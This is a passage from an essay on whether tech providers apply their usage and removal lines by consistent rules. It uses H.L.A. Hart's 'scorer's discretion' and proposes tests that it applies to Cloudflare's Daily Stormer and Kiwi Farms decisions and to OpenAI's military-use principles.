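Either explanation could fit the same wording, so the company's later behaviour is better evidence of which one applies. A company that chose a broad phrase because it couldn't foresee the cases should be able to say more once a case arises. OpenAI didn't say more in its statement to Bloomberg about the drone swarm contest, which supports Shoker. But the principles OpenAI published in July 2026 list factors for reviewing targeting systems, which give outsiders more to dispute than a bare ban on weapons development.

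Shoker's claim about intent is harder to establish than her claim about effects. She was often asked for feedback on military policies at OpenAI, so she was well placed to judge, but she says she is drawing only on public reporting. The effects don't depend on intent, though. American courts strike down criminal laws so vague that people have to guess what they forbid, partly because officials could enforce them selectively. That doctrine doesn't bind private companies, but their executives can also apply vague terms selectively, and a lucrative customer gives them a motive.

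Hart's comparison with games helps distinguish useful discretion from the kind Shoker objects to. Players may appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer will sometimes make mistakes, but is still supposed to apply a scoring rule. Hart contrasts this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so nobody can accuse the scorer of a mistake. A contract that lets a provider end service at its sole discretion, as Cloudflare's did in 2017, comes close to this second game unless the provider also commits to reasons it will follow.

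### Tests for a provider's line

A customer or a journalist can check for this commitment without settling whether the line is in the best place.

- **Stated reason.** The provider explains its decision when it makes it, with a reason that could apply to someone else.
- **Consistency.** It treats the next customer who fits the reason the same way, or explains what is different.
- **Notice.** Customers can find out beforehand what will cross the line, and afterwards which rule they broke.
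- **Appeal.** Someone other than the person who made the decision can reverse it.
- **Revision.** The provider reviews the line when the facts change and announces what it has altered.

Reasons are the easiest of these to fake. Hart discusses judges who might decide on a hunch and then pick a rule to justify the decision. He thinks the most important sign that people really applied a rule is that they are ready to cite it to justify their actions when challenged. They can also show that they accept the rule by following it in other cases and criticising departures from it, including their own. The same scrutiny should apply to Cloudflare's shared explanation for its three removals, which it published more than five years after dropping the Daily Stormer.

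| Test | Daily Stormer, 2017 | Kiwi Farms, 2022 | OpenAI's "appropriate human judgment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Weak: the site's claim about Cloudflare | Pass: an immediate threat to life | Pass: people should remain responsible for the use of force |
| Consistency | Fail: equally vile sites probably stayed | Uncertain: Cloudflare disowned the precedent | Unknown while decisions are unpublished |
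| Notice | Fail: the policy was neutrality | Fail: the policy of three days earlier pointed the other way | Partial: published factors, but no thresholds |
| Appeal | None mentioned | None mentioned in the announcement | None mentioned in the principles |
| Revision | Partial: Cloudflare later doubted the decision | Partial: a later explanation, but no clear new rule | Promised |

Cloudflare does better in routine cases. According to its December 2022 account, it generally notifies users of complaints, gives them a chance to respond and lets them ask for reconsideration. If it removes content it hosts, it may restore the content after hearing from the website's operator.

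Notice and appeal are harder to offer in an emergency, but a provider can postpone them instead of dropping them. Initial Charge (2022), a personal blog, quotes a complaint, apparently from the operator of the forum Kiwi Farms, about receiving only "a vague suspension notice". It also asks whether Cloudflare would lift the block if the forum removed illegal posts and cooperated with the police. Cloudflare could have blocked the forum on Saturday and told the operator on Monday which threats had prompted the decision, unless the police needed them kept secret. It could also have added an exception to its policy for immediate threats to life that the police can't deal with in time, and promised to review each use of the exception within a fixed number of days.
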